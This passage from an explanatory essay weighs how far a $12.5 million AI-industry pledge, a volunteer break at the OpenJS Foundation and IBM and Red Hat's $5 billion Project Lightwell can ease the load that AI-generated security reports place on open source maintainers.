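In March, AI companies pledged $12.5 million to help maintainers deal with AI-generated reports. The donors were Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to The Machine Herald's *Seven AI Companies Pledge $12.5 Million to Shield Open Source Maintainers* (2026), an AI-written news article. ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports* names two recipients within the Linux Foundation: Alpha-Omega, which funds open source security work, and the Open Source Security Foundation.

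At $72 an hour, $12.5 million pays for about 174,000 hours of work, or 87 engineers for a year. Split evenly among the 680 projects that have received reports from Anthropic, it is about $18,400 each, or some 255 hours. That would greatly help a volunteer who has three hours a week, but it would pay for a full-time security engineer at each project for less than two months.

The effect also depends on what the money buys. Tools that sort reports can free time for repairs, and a grant that lets a maintainer work fewer hours elsewhere adds capacity directly. Paying for more scanning would lengthen the queue. The pledge and the partnership with Alpha-Omega that Anthropic announced in May were both mainly meant to help with triage, so any gain in repairs is likely to be indirect.

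Money can't instantly produce people who know a project's code, either. *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026) reports that unpaid volunteers do most of the security triage and patching in the JavaScript world. To give them a rest, the OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, stopped its security work from 17 September to 6 October. Express, one of the six projects in the MDASH pilot, joined the break. No emergency came up, but the foundation still published 34 CVEs that September, its highest monthly total so far, despite working for only just over half the month.

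Larger sums are available for companies that depend on open source. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched Project Lightwell in May with $5 billion, 400 times the AI companies' pledge. Its stated purpose is to serve Red Hat's business customers who run at-risk versions of open source software. The project could add a great deal of repair capacity, but volunteers will benefit only if Red Hat's engineers also get their fixes accepted into the original projects, where a maintainer will still need to review each one.
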